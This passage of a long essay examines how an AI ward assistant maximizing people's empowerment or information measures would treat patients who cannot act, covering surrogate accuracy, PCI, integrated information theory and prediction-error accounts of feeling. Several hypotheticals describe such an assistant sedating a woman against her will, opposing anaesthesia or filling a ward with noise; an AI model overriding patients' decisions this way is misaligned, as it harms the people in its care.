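|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 50% | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| 10% | −3.47 | −2.47 |
| 0% | −3.32 | −3.32 |

With ζ = 2, a treatment that works one time in ten scores worse than no treatment. The break-even success rate is 20 per cent, twice the weight on pain. This happens because the preference for reliability penalises making pain less certain. Setting ζ to 1 removes the problem. For a person who cannot act, the sum inside the logarithm is then the average weight of what might happen to him, which is how economists ordinarily calculate expected welfare. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow ζ = 1, but Heitzig and Potham's reliability axiom rules it out.

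Weights also help people who can act. Earlier, the woman with toothache scored 6 bits because she could still reach 64 states of the room. If every comfortable outcome has a weight of 0.9 and every painful one 0.1, the ache reduces her score from 5.85 bits to 2.68. A patient whose button reliably gives or withholds relief scores log2 (0.9 + 0.1), or 0 bits, while one whose pump keeps her comfortable scores −0.15. The button still scores slightly higher because it gives the patient a choice, but the assistant now has a far stronger reason to refill an empty pump than to replace a working one with a button.

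Pain is bad for the person who feels it, but no table of probabilities contains that fact, so somebody has to supply it through the weights.

Heitzig and Potham suggest having the assistant form beliefs about people's actual goals and average over them, instead of adding the goals up equally. It would begin with no idea what a person wants and learn from what she does. This fails for the man who cannot act. If the assistant begins by considering comfort and pain equally likely to be his goal, each gets a weight of one half, so every score falls by exactly 1 bit and the ranking doesn't change. It then learns nothing from him, because he behaves the same way whatever he wants.

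How likely a person is to have a goal is also different from how good it would be for her to attain it. An adult in severe pain will usually both want relief and benefit from it. A newborn about to have surgery may have no goal concerning the anaesthetic, but getting it is still good for her.

### What a patient would have chosen

For an adult who could once decide for herself, the best evidence is what she wanted then. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never write down their treatment wishes in advance, and that written instructions often don't cover the situation that arises. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably.

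When a patient can't choose for herself and has left no instructions, doctors in many countries ask a relative or another surrogate for a substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) separates this into the factual question of what the patient would choose in these circumstances if she were able to, and the moral claim that others ought to do what she would choose. The standard respects the autonomy she used to have.

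Surrogates often wrongly predict what patients would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) drew on 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates tried to predict their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and neither did surrogates who had talked with the patient about the patient's wishes.

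Later evidence shows a similar average. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71 per cent, with a range from 33 to 100. It also includes a study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with noticeably higher accuracy, so talking may help.

High agreement can also be misleading when nearly everybody wants the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports that 200 patients and their surrogates agreed 96 per cent of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug for an imagined stroke. But 195 of the patients wanted it, and the surrogates identified only one of the five who did not. Over all four scenarios, agreement was 76.5 per cent, hardly better than chance given how often each answer came up.

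A simple rule can do equally well for the same reason. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule which predicts that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 per cent. But the rule fails everyone whose wishes are unusual. In one survey they cite, 75 per cent of American adults would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, but the other 25 per cent did not give that answer.

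More than 90 per cent of the scenarios in the 16 studies concerned treatment to save or prolong life. They provide little evidence on whether a relative can tell that a patient would rather not be in agony. Hardly anyone would get that wrong, so a designer can give comfort far more weight than severe pain without consulting a surrogate. Individual wishes matter more when relief has a drawback, such as drowsiness on the day a daughter is due to visit.

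Newer proposals call for training a language model on a patient's own messages and writing to predict her choices. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the writing shows what she wanted, people can read it themselves, and if it doesn't, the prediction at best reflects correlations among other people. The first half of this objection seems a little too quick, since people making decisions at a bedside don't have time to read twenty years of email. But the second half applies fully to a patient who left nothing relevant behind, because the weight the model produced for her would really be the weight for people like her.

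### What would be good for her

For a newborn, who has no earlier wishes to follow, the usual standard is best interests, which Wilkinson and colleagues describe as promoting a child's overall welfare and health and avoiding harm. Parents play an important part in the decision, but they usually cannot make choices likely to cause the child serious harm.

Wilkinson and colleagues also consider predicting what a child will later prefer. They think such predictions could support a judgment about an older child's best interests, but cannot provide a substituted judgment like those made for adults. One difficulty is that a decision can shape the preferences that seem to justify it. A child who grows up with a treatment may come to endorse it partly because she had it, and would perhaps have been as content without it. The newborn who will die within three weeks will have no later preferences to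 predict, but her pain matters to her best interests now.

Best interests can also be hard to judge. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that many medical decisions have no single best answer, because the risks and benefits depend on what the patient values. Surrogates often combine the two standards. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to her preferences. Five of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* rejected software that predicts preferences because they based decisions on the patient's best interests.

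The two standards are suited to setting weights for different people. The woman who asked for sedation before she lost consciousness has supplied her own weights. For the newborn, doctors and parents have to judge how bad a procedure is for her and how much good it will do, and they can be wrong. Both standards leave some uncertainty, but weighting all goals equally would ignore the judgment about the newborn's pain entirely.

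### A separate welfare term or a duty of care

A designer could instead leave the measure of power alone and add a second term for how well a person is doing:

total = power + λW.

W could be the chance that she is comfortable over the next hour, and λ is the number of bits that a comfortable hour is worth. This works best with channel capacity, because the man who cannot act always has a capacity of zero. With any positive λ, certain comfort then ranks above an even chance of it, and an even chance ranks above certain pain. If the designer uses individual power with ζ = 2, the welfare term has to outweigh the penalty for uncertainty. An even chance of relief beats certain pain only if λ is above 2, and λ has to be above about 2.9 for every chance of relief, however small, to beat none.

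The number also has to be large enough to outweigh the loss of other people's options. Turning a patient reduced his nurse's options by 0.09 bits. If turning him raises his chance of a comfortable hour by ten percentage points, an hour of comfort must be worth nearly 1 bit for the assistant to approve. Sedating the dying woman meant a loss of 2 bits an hour, so each hour of pain relief must be worth more than 2 bits.

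But suppose λ is 3, and another patient with 2 bits would rather stay awake in pain to finish a letter. The assistant compares 2 bits for staying awake with 3 bits for a comfortable sleep, so it favours sedating her against her will. To prevent this, the designer would need a further rule that a person's decision takes priority whenever she can make one.

Weighted goals set the same kind of exchange rate less visibly. If a comfortable outcome has a weight of 0.9 and a painful one 0.1, nine painful options are worth one comfortable outcome. The dying woman has only four options, all painful, so she scores log2 0.4, or −1.32 bits. Sedation scores −0.15 if it counts as comfort, so the assistant supports it. A woman in the same agony who could still reach 64 states would score 2.68 awake, and the assistant would oppose sedating her unless agony had a weight below about 0.014. A separate term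 has the advantage that anyone can see what λ is and argue about it.

Under a fixed duty of care, the assistant could maximize power only among plans that keep every patient's chance of severe untreated pain below, say, 5 per cent an hour. It could not exceed that limit for one patient, however many options doing so would give the rest of the ward. The designer would still have to define severe pain and find a way to detect it, and the assistant would treat a 4 per cent risk as no worse than none unless its objective also included a welfare term.

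Heitzig and Potham consider reversing the constraint, so that the assistant would serve whoever it was working for, provided that aggregate power did not fall in the long run. This could protect people from a carer who makes too many decisions for them. But it could rule out sedating the dying woman at her request, unless someone else gained enough power to offset the loss.

They warn that a constraint on power may be impossible to satisfy. The same is true of a duty of care. If two patients need morphine and the ward has one dose, no plan keeps both patients' pain below the limit. The designer then needs a second rule, such as giving the dose to whoever is in worse pain, which again requires judging how bad the pain is for each patient.

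## Measuring what reaches a person and what happens in the brain

If two silent patients need morphine and the ward has one dose, the staff must find out which patient is in worse pain, and a record of the patients' actions will not help. Besides measuring the effects of a person's actions, information theory can describe how the world affects her, or how one part of her brain affects the rest. On some measures of this kind, a motionless patient scores well above zero.

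### Plasticity

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, turn the channel round. Empowerment runs from an agent's actions to its later observations. Plasticity runs from its observations to its later actions:

P = max I(O → A), with the maximum taken over a chosen set of environments.

The arrow stands for directed information. When a person and her surroundings influence each other, ordinary mutual information mixes the two directions. Directed information separates them by going through events in order. At each step it adds what the observations so far reveal about the next action, beyond what earlier actions had already revealed:

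I(O → A) = Σ_i I(O_1…O_i; A_i | A_1…A_(i−1)).

Suppose a woman's phone rings in half of all ten-minute periods, at random, and she gets up whenever it rings and at no other time. Her plasticity is 1 bit per period, but it would be zero if she never got up.

Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. In their model, the agent and the environment each take in the history so far and output a signal, so swapping their names turns one into the other. If the ringing phone affects the woman by 1 bit, her plasticity is 1 bit, and so is her surroundings' empowerment over her. When two people play poker and each sees only the other's moves, one player's plasticity is the other's empowerment.

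They also prove that nobody can have the most of both at once. Over the same T steps,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ T log2 N,

where N is the number of possible actions or the number of possible observations, whichever is smaller. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end the light goes on and off at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse has the most to react to. At the other end the lever controls the light completely, and the mouse has the most influence. In the rooms between, it gains one as it loses the other. The limit applies to a single period, so an agent can be receptive at one time and influential at another.

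Plasticity measures how much a person's observations affect their actions, so it suits a patient, who is by definition somebody to whom things happen, less well than it first appears. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) gives its highest possible rate as log2 |A| bits per step, where |A| is the number of actions. For a man who can only lie still, that is log2 1, or zero. He may hear every word and feel every needle, but since he does the same thing whatever he observes, his observations carry no information about his actions. Abel and colleagues intended this. They required that an agent which always does the same thing have zero plasticity, and they suggest that a system is an agent only if its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero.

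The measure can even rank patients in the wrong order. A patient in unresponsive wakefulness may startle at loud noises by reflex. If the designer counts any movement as an action, that patient has some plasticity, while a fully conscious man with complete paralysis has none.

Maximizing plasticity would not be good for people who can respond, either. Lucas and Precup trained a simulated agent to seek plasticity in a world with two rooms. In one room the agent could control where it went, and in the other every move took it to a random place. It headed for the random room, because only that room kept giving it something new to react to. In a smaller test, the policy their method found had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. An assistant trying to maximize patients' plasticity would have reason to fill a ward with unpredictable noises, provided the patients reacted to them.

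Abel and colleagues mention a variant that ends in the agent's internal state instead of its actions:

I(O → S).

This includes the paralysed man. If his wife and a nurse are equally likely to speak to him, and he remembers which of them did, he scores 1 bit. But a digital camera's internal state also depends on what is in front of it. With a million independent light sensors, each either on or off, it could score up to a million bits per picture. Abel and colleagues suggest the variant for studying agents with limited memory and do not claim that it detects feeling.

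Replacing a man's constant pain with constant comfort also wouldn't raise this measure, because neither carries any information. If a machine hurt or soothed him at random every minute, he would score one bit per minute.

### Magnetic pulses and compression

A measure that excludes the camera has to take account of how the parts of a system affect one another. Brain researchers have one that does this for people. Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced it as the perturbational complexity index, or PCI. The idea behind it is that a conscious brain is both integrated, with distant areas affecting one another, and differentiated, with areas responding in their own ways. To test for both, researchers disturb the brain and see how complicated the response is:

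1. A coil held against the head gives off a brief magnetic pulse, which passes through the skull and sets off nerve cells in a small patch of the brain's surface. The researchers repeat this a hundred times or more and average the results.
2. An EEG with about 60 electrodes records the response over the next 300 milliseconds.
3. Software estimates where in the brain the response came from. It fills in a table with a row for each location and a column for each moment, entering 1 where the pulse caused significant activity and 0 elsewhere.
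4. A compression algorithm, similar to those that shrink computer files, counts how many different patterns make up the table.
5. The researchers adjust the count for the share of 1s, so that a response doesn't score higher just because more of the brain was active.

In symbols,

PCI = c log2 L / (L × H),

where c is the number of patterns, L is the number of cells in the table, and H is the entropy of a cell picked at random. A table of random 0s and 1s scores close to 1.

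A brain can score low in two ways. The response may die out near the coil, which leaves most of the table empty, or it may spread everywhere in one slow wave, which fills the table with repetitions that compress easily. Casali reports both in one person, who scored 0.51 when awake. In deep sleep, a pulse of the same strength produced a brief local response and a score of 0.21. A stronger pulse set off a wave across the whole brain, but the score was only 0.23.

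The patient doesn't have to listen, understand, cooperate or move. Results from Casali's study, with ketamine added from a later one, were as follows.

| State | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Deep sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Ketamine | 6 | 0.35–0.55 |
| Unresponsive wakefulness | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
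| Minimally conscious | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Locked-in | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

The two locked-in patients could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down, but they scored as high as healthy people who were awake. One volunteer also scored 0.46 in the stage of sleep when most dreams occur, and reported a dream on waking.

The ketamine results are the best evidence that the index tracks consciousness rather than responsiveness. In *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015) gave each of 18 volunteers propofol, xenon or ketamine until nothing could rouse them. The 12 who had propofol or xenon scored low and described no experiences afterwards, although one had an impression of having felt something just before waking. The six who had ketamine had zero empowerment over their surroundings while unresponsive,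 but they averaged 0.44, close to their waking average of 0.48, and all six described long, vivid and emotional dreams unrelated to the room.

Volunteers gave these reports afterwards and may have forgotten what they experienced. In the anaesthesia study described earlier, some volunteers reported dreams after propofol, so a low score may not always mean that the person experienced nothing. Sarasso and colleagues reasonably think it unlikely that all 12 of their volunteers forgot, but the sample is small.

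### The cutoff and its tests

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) turned the index into a test in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*. They measured 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. Some were healthy and others had brain injuries but could communicate. A cutoff of 0.31 separated every conscious state from every unconscious one. The researchers chose that cutoff using the same 150 people, so the perfect separation is weaker evidence than it would be in a new group.

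They then applied it to patients who could not communicate. Of 38 who were minimally conscious by bedside examination, 36 scored above the cutoff. Brain scans and EEG tests that require patients to follow commands have done far worse, missing most of the people who could obey commands at the bedside. Of 43 patients diagnosed as vegetative, 9 also scored above the cutoff.

Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, repeated the test in Moscow with the same cutoff. Eleven of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above it, as did 4 of 11 diagnosed as unresponsive. The analysts did not know the diagnoses, but they included Casarotto, so the team was not fully independent. Six months later, one of the four high-scoring unresponsive patients had become minimally conscious, two had not improved, and the fourth patient's outcome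 was unknown.

Nobody can check directly whether those high scorers were conscious. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, make the general point that experience is private, so deciding whether someone else is conscious always takes an inference. Here, researchers use results from people who can report their experience to draw conclusions about people who can't. That seems reasonable for an adult whose brain responds as a waking brain does, and the patients in Moscow were all between 19 and 55. It seems much less secure for a newborn, whose brain is still developing.

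A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. The pulse produces no measurable response where the tissue is badly damaged, so researchers try several places and keep the highest result. Half of the Moscow patients had only one place tested because of tiredness and injuries, and Sinitsyn and colleagues acknowledge that some of the scores may be too low.

Still, the index shows that an information measure can track consciousness in people who cannot move, but it doesn't measure how they feel. None of these studies compared people in pain with people who were comfortable, and the table of 0s and 1s doesn't record whether an experience is pleasant. A patient enjoying a piece of music and a patient in agony could both score 0.5.

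### Integrated information theory

PCI grew out of the same line of thought as integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, one of Casali's co-authors, has developed since 2004. The theory goes much further than the index, because it is meant to explain what consciousness is. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts constrain the system's past and future more together than they would separately. This amount is called integrated information and written Φ (phi).

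In a simplified version of the calculation, two lamps update once a second. If each lamp copies the other, the pair's present state completely determines its next state, which is 2 bits of information. If random signals replace the wires between the lamps, neither lamp's present state helps predict its next one. Both bits are lost, so the pair has 2 bits of integrated information (Φ). If each lamp copied itself instead, the pair would also carry 2 bits, but separating the lamps would change nothing, so Φ would be zero.

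In larger systems, researchers find the cut that does the least damage, because a system is only as integrated as its weakest division. Among overlapping systems, they count only the one with the highest value. In the current version of the theory, *Integrated Information Theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis et al., 2023), they also calculate what every combination of parts contributes. The total gives the quantity of consciousness, and the way the contributions relate to each other gives its character, such as the difference between seeing red and hearing a bell.

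The camera's million light sensors do not affect one another, so cutting the camera in two would not change how any of them behaves, and its Φ as a whole is zero. A paralysed man's brain, by contrast, could have a very high Φ.

Suppose a designer weighted people by Φ, so that an hour of pain counted for Φ times its severity. The locked-in man would count fully, but a newborn whose brain had a tenth of an adult's integrated information would get a tenth of the weight. A surgeon's headache could then count ten times as much as a baby's equally bad pain. This is hard to accept, and it contradicts Singer's principle that equal pains deserve equal consideration. Someone could accept Tononi's theory of how much consciousness there is and still give every conscious person the same weight.

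Nobody could work out the weights, either. There are 2^(n−1) − 1 ways to divide a system of n parts in two. For 300 parts that is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a human brain has tens of billions of nerve cells. In practice, the designer would have to use a stand-in such as PCI. A study showing that PCI distinguishes waking from deep sleep gives no reason to think that a person who scores 0.6 has twice as much experience as one who scores 0.3.

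Even so, the theory's implications for simple machines make the weights look dangerous. In a 2014 blog post, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough network of simple logic gates could have more integrated information than a human brain, while doing nothing anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted this, replying that a regular grid of gates might well be conscious and that intuition is a poor guide to such cases. His reply is consistent, but a hospital that weighted beings by Φ would have to put such a grid ahead of all its patients.

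Doerig and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, object that the theory cannot be tested. Networks whose signals loop back can have a high Φ, while networks whose signals run only forwards have a Φ of zero. But for any network with loops, engineers could in principle build one without loops that responds identically to every input over any fixed period. The two would give the same answers to every question about their experiences, so no experiment based on reports could show that only one of them was conscious. Defenders answer that they start from what each of us knows about our own experience and then examine the inside of the system, not just its reports. That approach suits patients who cannot report anything, but it requires us to trust the theory in cases where nobody can check it.

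### The adversarial test of 2025

The Cogitate Consortium (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested some predictions of integrated information theory alongside those of a rival, global neuronal workspace theory. According to the rival theory, something becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with a large role for the front of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed beforehand on what each predicted, and researchers committed to neither then ran the experiments. They showed 256 people faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in people with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

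The results did not fully support either theory. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would carry the content of what people saw for as long as they saw it, and some areas there did respond for as long as the picture lasted. It also predicted lasting synchrony between these areas, which the researchers did not find. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the picture disappeared, but this was mostly missing.

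Supporters of integrated information theory count the results from the back of the brain as a success. They attribute the missing synchrony to the electrodes, which doctors had placed to treat epilepsy and which only sparsely covered the relevant areas. They may be right, but the prediction of synchrony still gained no support. The wider argument over the theory has been unusually bitter. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter in 2023 calling it pseudoscience, and in 2025 its critics and defenders restated their cases in *Nature Neuroscience*.

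More importantly for weighting people, nobody in the experiment calculated Φ. The experiment tested where and when the brain responds to a picture, so even complete success would not have shown that a higher Φ means more experience. PCI doesn't depend on the outcome, because its evidence comes from sleepers, volunteers and patients. Researchers who reject Tononi's theory can still use PCI.

### Could the structure of an experience show that it is bad?

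Integrated information theory has one advantage here over the measures that start from actions. Those measures use channel capacity, which doesn't change when outcomes are relabeled, so swapping pain and comfort leaves the score the same. Integrated information theory holds that the character of an experience lies in a pattern of relations. If that is right, agony and comfort should have different patterns, and relabeling them would not remove the difference.

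Finding a difference wouldn't show which pattern was the bad one. Michael Johnson's *Principia Qualia* (2016) conjectures that the more symmetrical the pattern, the more pleasant the experience. If this were true, a purely mathematical property would separate comfort from agony. The conjecture can't be checked directly at present, because nobody can work out the pattern for a human brain. Testing it would also mean asking many people how they felt and comparing their answers with the mathematics, so the knowledge that one pattern is worse than another would come from those answers.

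### Information that keeps a system alive

Another approach is to look for information that matters to the system that has it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs in order to keep existing. They measure continued existence with entropy, on the grounds that a living body stays within a narrow range of states and a dead one drifts out of it:

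V = −H(X_τ),

where X_τ is the state of the system at a later time τ. To find out whether information matters, they compare what happens normally with what would happen if someone scrambled the match between the system and its surroundings while leaving everything else alone:

ΔV = V(normal) − V(scrambled).

The amount of semantic information is the smallest part of the match that would have to survive for V to stay the same.

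Suppose a woman has two unlabelled bottles, one of heart medicine and one of poison, and knows which is which. That is 1 bit. To keep the arithmetic simple, imagine that a living body can be in 2^10 equally likely states and a dead one in 2^20. If she knows the right bottle she survives, and the entropy is 10 bits. If somebody scrambles her knowledge, she picks at random and has an even chance of dying, so the entropy is

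1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 16 bits.

Her 1 bit of knowledge is therefore worth 6 bits of V.

Now suppose one bottle holds a painkiller and the other salt water, and neither affects how long she lives. Whether she spends the evening in agony depends on knowing which is which, but scrambling that knowledge leaves V unchanged, so it counts as no semantic information.

A person on a ventilator and a feeding tube is in this position with nearly everything around her. Other people and machines keep her alive, so scrambling what her brain has registered about the room would not shorten her life. If the ventilator adjusts itself to the oxygen in her blood, the match between her oxygen level and the machine's settings matters for her survival, so the definition counts it. But it would count the same amount whether she were unconscious, comfortable or in terrible pain.

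Pain is itself information about damage, and animals have it because it helps them survive. It helps a woman who can pull her hand away from a stove. For a woman who can't move her hand or tell anyone about it, the pain no longer has that use, but it is still as awful. Kolchinsky and Wolpert were trying to explain what makes information meaningful to anything that maintains itself, including a bacterium looking for food. They don't offer a theory of welfare, and using their account as one would mean rating the bacterium above the woman who can't move or communicate.

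### Prediction errors as feelings

Some researchers do try to explain good and bad feeling in terms of information. Many of them start from the view that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and tries to reduce its errors. An observation's surprise is

−log2 p(observation),

where p is the probability the brain had given it. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, propose that we feel good when a quantity closely related to surprise is falling and bad when it is rising.

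A man who has been in agony for weeks might assign a probability of 0.99 to another hour of pain. Each such hour then carries only 0.014 bits of surprise, and because that amount doesn't change, this account implies that he feels neither good nor bad. If a nurse then finds a drug that works, the first hour of comfort carries 6.64 bits, and this rise in surprise should make his relief unpleasant. As he gets used to being comfortable, surprise falls and he should feel good for a while. Once it levels off, he should feel neither good nor bad, just as he supposedly did during the agony.

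Supporters of this approach reply that some predictions are not learned. A body is built to "expect" a normal temperature, enough oxygen and undamaged tissue, however often these expectations fail, so for the body pain is always surprising. If the man's body gives comfort a fixed probability of 0.99, each hour of agony carries 6.64 bits of surprise and each hour of comfort 0.014. This puts agony and comfort in the right order, provided that we measure the level of surprise and not its change.

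But that fixed 0.99 describes what the body is built to seek, not what is likely to happen to it. In the calculation, it works like the weights a designer might give to comfort and pain, except that it would be a fact about the man's own body instead of somebody's opinion. If researchers could read such weights off his brain, they would have learned something about his welfare. They would still need to show that what a body is built to seek feels good or is good for the person, since bodies evolved to survive and reproduce.

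*Deeply Felt Affect* (Hesp et al., 2021) links feeling to how confident an agent is in its own way of acting. Good feeling goes with rising confidence and bad feeling with falling confidence. This is plausible for somebody learning a job. But a man whose only option is to do nothing has no alternatives to become more or less confident about. Unless purely mental acts such as shifting his attention count as actions, his score on this measure stays the same, just as his empowerment does.

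There is good evidence that expectations affect how people feel. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge and colleagues (2014) had 26 people gamble for money and report from time to time how happy they were. Their happiness depended less on how much they had won overall than on whether recent results had beaten their expectations, and more than 18,000 people who played a similar game on their phones showed the same pattern. But the model works because the experimenters knew that winning money is better than losing it, so they could measure how much better or worse than expected each result was. A measure of surprise based only on probability gives the same number of bits to a pleasant event and a horrible one that are equally likely.

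### Who counts and what is good for them

These measures fail as objectives for an assistant, but PCI can still help the designer decide who counts as a moral patient. The designer has to decide separately what is good for those patients.

Maximizing PCI would be a bad way to do the second. Patients want anaesthesia because it makes them less conscious for a while, but an assistant maximizing PCI would oppose giving propofol to a woman having knee surgery, since it would lower her score from about 0.5 to about 0.2. The assistant would favour ketamine, which keeps the score near the waking level, even if it gave her nightmares.

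Using the index to decide who counts can correct mistakes that come from measuring action. A high score is a reason to treat an unresponsive man as someone who may be in pain, even if he fails every test that requires him to follow a command. But a high score should not be the only reason to count someone. The woman under propofol scores low and still counts, because she has a life to wake up to. A newborn shouldn't lose her claim to pain relief just because a cutoff based on other people doesn't fit her.

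Consider again whether a nurse should turn an unresponsive patient, at a cost of 0.09 bits and for a gain of ten percentage points in his chance of a comfortable hour. This time the gain counts only if he can feel anything. If p is the chance that he can, and λ is again the worth of a comfortable hour in bits, turning him is worthwhile when

p × 0.1 × λ > 0.09.

Without a test, the designer might set p at 9 in 43, the share of vegetative patients with high scores in Casarotto and colleagues' study. Then λ would have to be above 4.3. A high score that raised p to 0.9 would lower that threshold to 1, while a low score that reduced p to 0.05 would raise it to 18. The index can change p a great deal, but it can't determine λ.

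Multiplying by p also makes the assistant do less for people whose condition is hard to diagnose. Birch's precautionary principle suggests that any realistic chance of feeling is enough to warrant proportionate care. If the designer sets p to 1 for everyone above some low threshold, the patient with the low score gets turned at the same λ, slightly below 1, as the patient with the high score. If he feels nothing, the nurse has lost a few of her options for an hour.
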